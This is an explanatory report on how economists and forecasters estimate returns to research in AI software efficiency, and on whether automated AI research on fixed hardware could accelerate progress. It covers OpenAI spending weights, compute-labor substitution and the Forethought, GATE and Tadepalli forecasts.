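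The problem limited which industries Bloom and colleagues could study. They had a good price series for artificial lighting but left it out, according to a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, because they did not know how to construct a measure of all the relevant research effort. Cheaper light had depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

A narrower count can also grow more slowly than a broad one, as it does for computer chips, because chip companies expanded into other kinds of research. Bloom and colleagues reported an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, but the rise is only eightfold in their narrower count, which excludes research unrelated to semiconductors. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much further the figure could fall. If half of the remaining research concerned other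 uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, the rise would be fourfold. If the average researcher also produced a quarter as many ideas because the most talented people had moved to other fields, effective effort would not have grown at all.

They present this as hypothetical and consider it implausible that effort really stayed constant. But the less extreme adjustments also change r considerably. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of 0.35 log points a year. The growth-ratio estimate of r is 5.2 with the 18-fold rise in researchers, 7.2 with the eightfold rise and 10.9 with the fourfold one.

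Ideally, an analyst would use whichever measure of effort best predicted progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that this rarely works, because often no available measure predicts progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no influence.

### The same efficiency growth with different counts

The table holds efficiency growth at 1.0 log point a year, close to the usual figure for language models, and changes only the measure of research labor. The growth rates for authors and papers are those implied by the published estimates of r.

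| Measure of research labor | Growth (log points per year) | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2022 to 2025 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Authors of deep-learning papers on computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Deep-learning papers on language | 0.52 | 1.9 |

All three values are above 1, but this depends on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grew by 0.64 log points a year, the rate Forethought calculated for training runs of a fixed size, the values would be about 0.75, 1.0 and 1.2. The choice between staff and papers would then determine whether r was above or below the threshold of 1.

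Counting all researchers in the American economy would be too broad to give a meaningful r, because almost none of them worked on anything related to language models. Their number grew 5.15% a year, and dividing 1.0 log point by that rate gives an r of about 20.

Tadepalli tested how much forecasts depend on the growth of research labor. He set that growth at 0.86 log points a year, let it vary from 0.64 to 1.15, and ran 200,000 simulations of whether AI progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. Knowing the true growth of research labor would remove 11% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. However, his range is centered on laboratory headcount and excludes both the 0.52 implied by the paper count and the 0.46 that would follow if ability declined as steeply as it did in the American data. Widening the range to include them would probably raise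 the 11%.

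## Experiment compute as a research input

The number of AI researchers and the compute available to them both grow every year. Estimating r from the number of researchers alone attributes all the progress to them, including any that came from running more and larger experiments. In a calculation for OpenAI, counting compute lowers r from about 1.3 to 0.96. The correction matters much more for the feedback loop, because AI systems that do research add labor but not compute. With compute fixed, the comparable figure is only about 0.3.

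The same omission affects studies of research in general. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) point out in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* that most growth models treat researchers' labor as the only input to new ideas. In the United States, research equipment and other R&D capital grew by 3.4% a year from 1968 to 2019, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1%. In a model that omits R&D capital, the effects of that capital appear as changes in researchers' productivity. The Stockfish estimate partly avoids this problem because each test on Fishtest combines a developer's idea with computing time.

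### Weighting inputs by their share of spending

Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff, quadruples its experiment compute and sees efficiency quadruple. Dividing efficiency doublings by staff doublings gives an r of 2, and dividing by compute doublings gives 1. The correct r lies between 1 and 2 and depends on how much each input contributes.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort, g_R, as a weighted average:

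$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

Here g_i is the growth rate of input i and S_i is its share of research spending. The inputs are human researchers, experiment compute, and the compute that runs AI research assistants. If the laboratory in the example splits its budget equally between staff and experiments, effort doubles 1.5 times and r is 2/1.5, or 1.33.

Spending shares work as weights if the company minimizes its costs, because it then moves money between compute and staff until an extra dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. If it spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff, 1% more compute costs $600,000 and 1% more staff costs $400,000. The extra compute must therefore add 1.5 times as much research as the extra staff, which matches the ratio of the spending shares.

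The match fails if the company can't adjust its inputs freely. For example, if it can't hire as many good researchers as it wants at the going wage, an extra researcher is worth more than the salary. The formula then gives labor too little weight and compute too much.

An analyst who knows only total spending can estimate the growth of research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. Suppose a budget triples, growing by 1.10 log points, with 60% spent on compute and 40% on wages. If compute prices fall by 0.30 log points and wages rise by 0.10, the weighted average price falls by 0.14 and research effort grows by 1.24. Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research, where compute prices fall rapidly but wages don't.

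### The calculation for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill applied this kind of weighting to OpenAI for 2022 to 2025.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1.3 log points a year | OpenAI's annual compute spending |
| Growth of labor | 0.85 log points a year | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Weight on compute | 0.67 | Compute's share of research spending |
| Growth of efficiency | 1.1 log points a year | Estimates of training efficiency for language models |

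With these values,

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} = \frac{1.1}{1.15} \approx 0.96.$$

Ho and Whitfill base the weight on compute on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute is 59% of that total. They estimate that the share would be about 75% if they counted only research staff, included pay in company shares and used a broader definition of R&D. They use the midpoint of the two figures, about 67%.

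The choice of weight hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with a weight of 0.59 and 0.93 with 0.75. The weight would have no effect if both inputs grew at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they get an r of 1.

On fixed hardware, the weight matters a great deal. Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb-Douglas function, in which research effort is K^ε L^(1−ε), where K is compute, L is labor and ε is the weight on compute. If AI systems supply the labor, L rises in proportion to efficiency, A, while K stays the same. Effort then rises only as A^(1−ε), and the condition for accelerating progress becomes

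$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r > 1.$$

For OpenAI, the left-hand side is 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.32. It rises to 0.40 with the lower weight on compute and falls to 0.23 with the higher one. Ho and Whitfill note that their other estimates also fall below 1 when divided by three. The median for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, although the top of its 90% interval is still above 1, at 1.07.

Small errors in the inputs would not bring the OpenAI figure up to 1. With the same growth rates, compute's weight would have to be below about 0.16. With a weight of 0.67, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year, faster than even Scher's best guess of 20-fold.

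Using spending to measure compute growth likely makes the estimate of r too high, because a dollar buys more computing each year. If the price of an operation fell by 25% a year, the quantity of compute grew by about 1.59 log points instead of 1.3. That would lower r to 0.82 and the fixed-hardware figure to 0.27.

### Whether more researchers can make up for less computing

Under a Cobb-Douglas function, extra labor always speeds up research, even if compute never grows. Whether this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

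When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so extra researchers could replace some experiments by choosing more promising ideas and stopping failed runs early. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. For example, researchers might think of a hundred good ideas but have enough compute to test only ten. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives a separate condition for each case. The table gives these conditions in the notation of the Jones law.

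| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for accelerating progress on fixed hardware | With the OpenAI figures |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 | 0.96, just short |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − ε)r above 1 | 0.32, far short |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | Not met unless improvements get easier to find |

The last condition is so strict because a fixed amount of compute caps research effort when the inputs are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited labor could speed up progress, giving compute and labor equal weight. The maximum speedup is w^(σ/(σ−1)), where w is compute's weight today. If compute instead gets the two-thirds weight derived from OpenAI's spending, the maximum speedups are much lower.

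| σ | Maximum speedup, equal weights | Maximum speedup, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

Growiec and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 for American R&D as a whole, and a study of American manufacturing found about 0.7. Forethought doubts that such values apply to AI, because the usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise labor by many orders of magnitude. Forethought also considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. It favors a σ between 0.83 and 1, which would let progress accelerate for some time before compute limited it.

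A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that the essay's ceiling on the speed of progress depends on treating today's mix of labor and compute as special. In a world with the same computers but only one slow researcher, the commenter argued, the same formula would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress only 32-fold, a ceiling that today's AI companies have probably already passed. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that he found this persuasive for raw compute, because the ratio of compute to labor has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He thought the objection had less force if the scarce input was experiments close in size to the largest training runs.

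### Opposite answers from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year they estimated staff numbers, wages, research compute and the rental price of computing. They then fitted

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right) + \text{constant},$$

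with a separate constant for each company. A steep slope means that companies moved strongly toward compute as it became cheaper relative to labor.

The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labor appear to be strong substitutes. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

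The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies used much more compute per employee as it became cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for labor. But they didn't replace near-frontier experiments with labor as those experiments became more expensive, which suggests that experiments and labor are complements.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute appears on both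 sides of the equation.

Other evidence casts doubt on the one-third ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, though the two sources may define training differently. A reader of an early draft also calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. An error by the same factor every year would not affect the estimate of σ, but an error that varied with prices would bias it.

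Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The best test they propose is to give research teams random amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Splitting the credit between people and computers

Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the Stockfish estimate, has observed that efficiency in many kinds of software has tended to improve at about the same rate as hardware, both before and after the rise of deep learning. He considers this evidence that software research and computing are complements. If researchers need experiments to make progress, software efficiency can't improve faster than hardware for long.

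The pattern fits some of the better measurements. Over about 20 years, linear programming solvers became nine times as fast and desktop computers about 20 times as fast, so software progress was 73% as large as hardware progress on a log scale. For language models, the 2.7-fold yearly growth in efficiency is 70% as large as the 4.1-fold growth in training compute, also on a log scale. SAT solvers provide no independent support, because Erdil and colleagues set the solvers' efficiency growth equal to Moore's law.

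But other causes could produce the same pattern. Investors who expect a field to succeed pay for both researchers and computers, so efficiency and hardware could grow together even if researchers needed few experiments. Some algorithms also save more compute in larger training runs, so bigger computers raise measured efficiency directly. Even if experiments drive progress, a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1) with a large weight on compute would also make software keep pace with hardware. The pattern is therefore better evidence that compute matters than that σ is below 1.

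Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a thought experiment to estimate the relative weights of compute and labor in AI research. From his own guesses and some poll answers, he judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, once they had time to adapt. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labor.

He estimated that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold. He put labor growth at only 1.6-fold, after allowing for weaker recruits and the inefficiency of working in parallel. His first calculation contained an algebra error, which another participant in the discussion corrected. The corrected r is

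$$r = \frac{\ln 3.5}{0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln 1.6} \approx 1.5,$$

and multiplying by labor's weight gives 0.9 on fixed hardware. If efficiency grew fourfold a year, the result would be 0.99. If researchers with a tenth of the compute worked three times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, it would be 0.72.

Greenblatt's result is nearly three times the 0.32 for OpenAI, partly because he gives compute less weight. With his weight of 0.4, the OpenAI growth rates would give 0.64. Most of the remaining difference comes from his lower figure for labor growth. Neither weight is based on observing a laboratory whose compute changed while its staff stayed the same.

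### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Forethought argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability on the same chips. Eth and Davidson likewise note that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If such improvements continued, a laboratory could run a growing number of experiments on fixed hardware.

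In the Cobb-Douglas case, this argument doesn't change whether progress accelerates, because efficiency gains made past experiments cheaper too. Suppose each gain in efficiency raises the number of experiments in full proportion. OpenAI's experiments then grew by 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 log points a year, which lowers r to

$$\frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 2.4 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.58.$$

Efficiency gains would now raise both inputs during automation, so we don't need to multiply by labor's share. The result is 0.58 instead of 0.32, still below 1. Under these assumptions, the two methods always give results on the same side of 1, since they describe the same history in different units.

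The argument matters more if σ is below 1, because a fixed number of experiments then limits how much extra labor can achieve. If the compute needed per experiment falls as quickly as the compute needed per unit of AI labor, both inputs grow and that limit disappears. Progress could then accelerate even if improvements don't get easier to find, provided that r exceeds 1 when measured with the growing number of experiments.

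A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those that use 1% as much compute as the largest training run. When algorithms improve, companies usually train a better model with the same compute, so an experiment of that relative size needs as much compute as before. In support of this view, Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that his team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

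Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. Rapid growth in the number of researchers could have hidden some of the effect, but not if extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

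Counting only near-frontier experiments also raises the historical estimate of r. If OpenAI's research compute and largest training runs grew at the same rate, the number of these experiments stayed constant, so growth in labor must account for all the growth in efficiency.

| How experiments are counted | Growth in experiments (log points per year) | r | Figure to compare with 1 on fixed hardware |
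|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Experiments at a fixed capability | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

All three rows use the same data and a compute weight of 0.67. The value in the last row is above 1 even though it uses the skeptic's measure of experiments. The near-frontier argument implies that progress would slow down only if σ is below 1, and the direct evidence for that in AI is Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

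### AI systems as uncounted researchers

Since 2025, AI systems have done part of the research at AI companies, and headcounts omit this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments, though people still choose most of the research goals.

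It is hard to say how much labor this adds. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

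If such a gain arrived within one year, it would add its natural logarithm to that year's labor growth. The table shows how this would change the OpenAI estimate if efficiency still grew by 1.1 log points.

| Gain in output per employee over the year | Labor growth (log points) | r from labor alone | r with compute included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 1.4 times | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
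| 2 times | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 times | 2.24 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Leaving out AI labor therefore makes r too high. This has little effect on estimates from older data. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research labor before 2025, and they got similar results when they excluded 2024 as a borderline year. The error would be much larger in an estimate based on recent efficiency growth and headcount alone. If efficiency grew tenfold in a year, dividing by headcount growth would give an r of 2.7, but the correct r would be only 1.5 if AI had also doubled each employee's output.

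The weighted-input formula can include AI labor as spending on the compute that runs AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this spending, but they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Even growth that fast adds little to research effort if the initial share is very small. For example, if the assistants' share of research spending rose from 0.05% to 5%, adding up share times growth over the six months would give only about 0.05 log points of extra effort.

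That calculation leaves out improvements in the assistants, since a better model can do more research with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose multiplying compute by a measure of the model's capability, but the size of this adjustment is very uncertain.

AI labor also makes it harder to separate research labor from experiment compute. In one Anthropic project, AI agents spent a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A headcount includes none of those hours, and a company's accounts might list the whole cost as experiment compute. As this kind of work grows, compute's share of research spending will rise partly because computers are doing the work of researchers. Using that share as the weight on experiments would then understate the importance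 of labor.

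## How forecasters turn historical ratios into a value for automated research

A historical estimate of r describes people doing research while their computing power grows. To forecast a feedback loop, an analyst needs a value for AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of computers. Three published forecasts make this conversion. Forethought applies a series of corrections to the computer vision estimate and ends at 1.2. Epoch AI uses 1.25 in a model of the world economy. Tadepalli gets 1.07, mainly from how quickly AI models become cheaper to run. These values are similar, but they measure different things, and fairly small changes to the inputs would move Forethought's and Tadepalli's below 1.

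### A range of 1 to 4 from several fields

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and consider the one for vision the most relevant. They add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a survey of algorithm families, the median family became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Over several decades, the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, or about 3.6 if both growth rates are measured in log points. The families varied widely, and nearly half barely improved, so r for those would be close to zero.

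Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates for two reasons. Post-training and methods that make a model run faster add to the gains from better training, and could raise r by up to a factor of 2. New capabilities, which efficiency measures only partly capture, could plausibly double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

The range of 1 to 4 describes research with growing computing power. For constant hardware, they lower it to about 0.5 to 2. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments. The high end applies if researchers can make much progress with methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. Tadepalli lists only the range of 1 to 4 when he compares published estimates, but 0.5 to 2 is the relevant range for a feedback loop on fixed hardware.

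### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

In Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same computers. To get a single central value, they start from the vision estimate of 1.4 and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Change | Running value | Basis |
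|---|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate | – | 1.4 | Data |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Some data, weighed by judgment |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgment |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgment |
| Researchers can't move on to larger machines | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Data, interpreted by judgment |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Judgment |

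The capability adjustment converts better researchers into an equivalent number of extra ones. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI researchers and learns to train models twice as efficiently. It uses the gain to train a better model, 1,000 copies of which do as much research as 4,000 copies of the old one. One doubling of training efficiency then counts as two doublings of software, so the factor is 2. Davidson and Houlden report that small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5. They chose 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

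The vision estimate also leaves out post-training, which can make models both more capable and faster. Davidson and Houlden limit this adjustment to 1.45 because post-training may have steeply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. They give no calculation for the figure.

The forecasters subtract only a quarter for the lack of growth in experiment computing, because the number of near-frontier experiments, which they consider the most important, hasn't been growing anyway. Post-training research also depends less on large experiments.

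Multiplying by 9/16 replaces Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for vision with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference between the two estimates to algorithms that work only on larger machines, though training methods that differed probably explain part of it.

The final deduction assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the physical limit on its efficiency. Davidson and Houlden put this limit about ten orders of magnitude away, so software could become about ten billion times as efficient. Each tenfold improvement lowers r by a tenth of 1.7, or 0.17. They expect three such improvements by 2030.

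### How much the corrections depend on judgment

The last deduction removes 30% of 1.7, which is the same as multiplying by 0.7. Together, the two upward corrections multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward ones multiply it by about 0.3. They nearly cancel, so the result is close to the starting value even though each correction is large.

Changing one factor can move the result across the threshold. The final r would be 1.0 with a capability factor of 1.7, and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5. Without the post-training adjustment, r would be 0.83. The result also depends on the starting value. With the same corrections, the starting value of 1.89 based on language-model papers becomes about 1.6, while the 1.2 based on OpenAI's staff becomes about 1.0.

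The adjustment for experiment computing is especially uncertain. Davidson and Houlden give labor and computing equal weight in their simulation. If both had grown at the same rate, freezing computing would cut r by half instead of a quarter, and the final value would be 0.8. Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates for OpenAI imply a cut of about three-quarters, which would lower the final value to 0.4. If only near-frontier experiments matter and their number has stayed constant, r needs no cut and the final value is 1.6.

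The distance to the limit is also largely a guess. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10^28 operations, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then guess how much better than a brain a learning system could become with better data and fewer biological constraints, and put the total gain at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Using 6 instead of 10 in the last step would give an r of 0.85, and using 16 would give 1.4.

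Davidson and Houlden divide and multiply their median estimate of r by three to get a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly over this range on a log scale, so r is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of this distribution is above 1, so they think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

The 1.2 is λ/β, the r of the historical estimates, multiplied by the weight on labor. The central assumptions are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a labor weight of 0.5, so λ/β is 2.4 and the product is 1.2. This figure already includes the effect of fixed computing, so it can be compared directly with 1.

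In the simulation, an r of 1.2 accelerates progress only gently. Each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Because r keeps falling, progress starts to slow once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit on a logarithmic scale.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of ordinary AI progress would happen within one year. Most of that speed comes from another assumption, that full automation immediately makes software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They also assume that software accounts for half of ordinary progress, so an eightfold speedup delivers four years' worth in one year even if r is exactly 1. The value of r matters more for extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in one year, which they give about a 20% chance.

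The forecasters also ran a version in which automation arrives gradually. Because this version simulates the software progress made before full automation, they skipped the final deduction and used a median r of 1.7. They also assumed more room for software to improve. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%.

### How GATE uses 1.25

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how the world economy might change as AI takes over more work. Its software component uses the Jones law of motion and measures research effort by spending. Epoch AI had to choose values for both λ and β, although most historical data give only their ratio.

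It took λ from Stockfish, rounding the estimate to 0.4. For r it used 1.25, a rough central value for fields including chess and computer vision. Since r = λ/β, this gives

$$\beta = \frac{0.4}{1.25} = 0.32.$$

This estimate combines numbers from different sources. With a β of 0.32, each doubling of efficiency slows progress to 80% of its previous pace, compared with 72% for the β fitted to Stockfish. Epoch AI allows β to range from 0.1 to 1. With the same λ, r then ranges from 4 down to 0.4, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's range.

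In GATE, the return to research spending is lower than 1.25 because Epoch AI assumes that spending 1% more increases research labor by only 0.35%. It therefore multiplies λ by 0.35 and uses an exponent of 0.14 on spending, so the returns per doubling of spending are 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. A tenfold increase in the research budget makes progress only 38% faster. GATE starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year, and spending would have to grow about fivefold a year to maintain that pace.

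Epoch AI lists the exponent as 0.0625 in its table of parameters, but derives 0.14 in the accompanying text and uses that value to calculate another parameter. The table probably contains an error, because 0.0625 is 0.25 × 0.25, which matches the text's description of the low end of the range.

In GATE, AI raises economic output, and the model then calculates how much of that output to invest in research, chips and other uses. Because better software does not translate directly into more AI researchers in the model, neither 1.25 nor 0.44 alone determines whether growth accelerates.

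GATE also has a much lower limit on software efficiency than Davidson and Houlden use. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, though Epoch AI calls this limit highly speculative. If Davidson and Houlden had used it in their last step, r would have fallen from 1.7 to about 0.4 by 2030.

### Why more copies may not replace a better researcher

The Jones equation adds up all research effort into one quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough researchers can make up for any difference in ability. For example, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher might not produce the discoveries that a better one would.

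This objection applies to Davidson and Houlden's capability factor, which assumes that a given improvement in researchers' ability is always worth the same increase in their number. If no number of copies can match a better model, a capability gain could be worth far more than the factor of 2 implies, but efficiency gains that only add copies could be worth much less. We therefore can't tell from this objection whether 1.2 is too high or too low.

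Davidson and Houlden call the conversion speculative and also calculate r without it, counting only reductions in the computing needed to run the same AI. Training efficiency overstates these reductions, because a fourfold reduction in training computing reduces the computing needed to run a model only two- to fourfold. The reduction is twofold if the developer halves both the model's size and the amount of training text, since the computing needed to run a model depends on its size. They therefore lower r from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2, because developers can also run models with less computing in other ways, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to smaller models.

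This version avoids the exchange rate, but it describes a loop in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more capable. It also omits the reductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns. Applying all three factors to a value between 1 and 2 would give about 0.3 to 0.6.

### Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07

Tadepalli instead treats efficiency and capability separately. He treats AI research as a set of many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing. In his model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

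Inference, the computing used to run finished models, determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli therefore bases half of his efficiency estimate on *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the price fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, or 1.17 log points.

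That estimate covers a small group of models from April 2024 to November 2025, so Tadepalli combined it with three longer-term estimates of training efficiency.

| Evidence | Log points per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training computing for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training computing for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |
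| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92. The last row comes from the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6 of that gain does not depend on larger training runs.

For growth in research effort, Tadepalli uses 0.86 log points a year, which is the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. The efficiency returns are

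$$r = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07,$$

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and self-sustaining growth requires a factor of at least 2.

The estimate of r is close enough to 1 that the choice of data determines whether it is above 1. Using only the inference estimate would give an r of 1.36. When Ho and Whitfill count experiment computing, they find that research effort grew by 1.15 log points a year, which would give an r of 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of about 4.4, but that count includes many people who don't work on the leading models.

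Even if r is 1.07, a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent acceleration. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His estimate is therefore comparable to Forethought's efficiency-only figure of 1 to 2, not to the 1.2 that already includes a deduction for experiments.

### The separate condition for capability

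In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone aren't enough because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can write code but not choose research directions, faster coding eventually leaves everyone waiting for the people who choose them. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because if AI learns new tasks without running more efficiently, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

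To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The capability returns are

$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

- g_h is the growth of the time horizon. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year.
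- s is the share of that growth due to better software. Tadepalli uses 0.46 and attributes the rest to more training computing.
- k describes how much work consists of long tasks. With a value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
- σ measures how easily some research tasks can make up for others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, because nobody has measured it for AI research.
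- g_R is the same 0.86 log points of growth in research effort.

The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This is further above 1 than the efficiency estimate, but the evidence for some of the inputs is weak. For example, the value of k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. At the low end of his range for k, 0.52, the capability returns would be about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that progress on one task could never make up for delays on another, would also give about 1.4.

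The model only partly avoids the objection about copies and quality. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, so many poor attempts can still equal one excellent attempt. His model can likewise represent AI becoming much better than any person at judging which ideas to pursue only as an efficiency gain on that task.

### Why efficiency accounts for most of the uncertainty

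Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all six inputs at random. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%. AI progress accelerated in the 49% where both held. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

Capability was sufficient but efficiency was not in 37% of the simulations, while the reverse was true in only 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. In Tadepalli's model, the lower return determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

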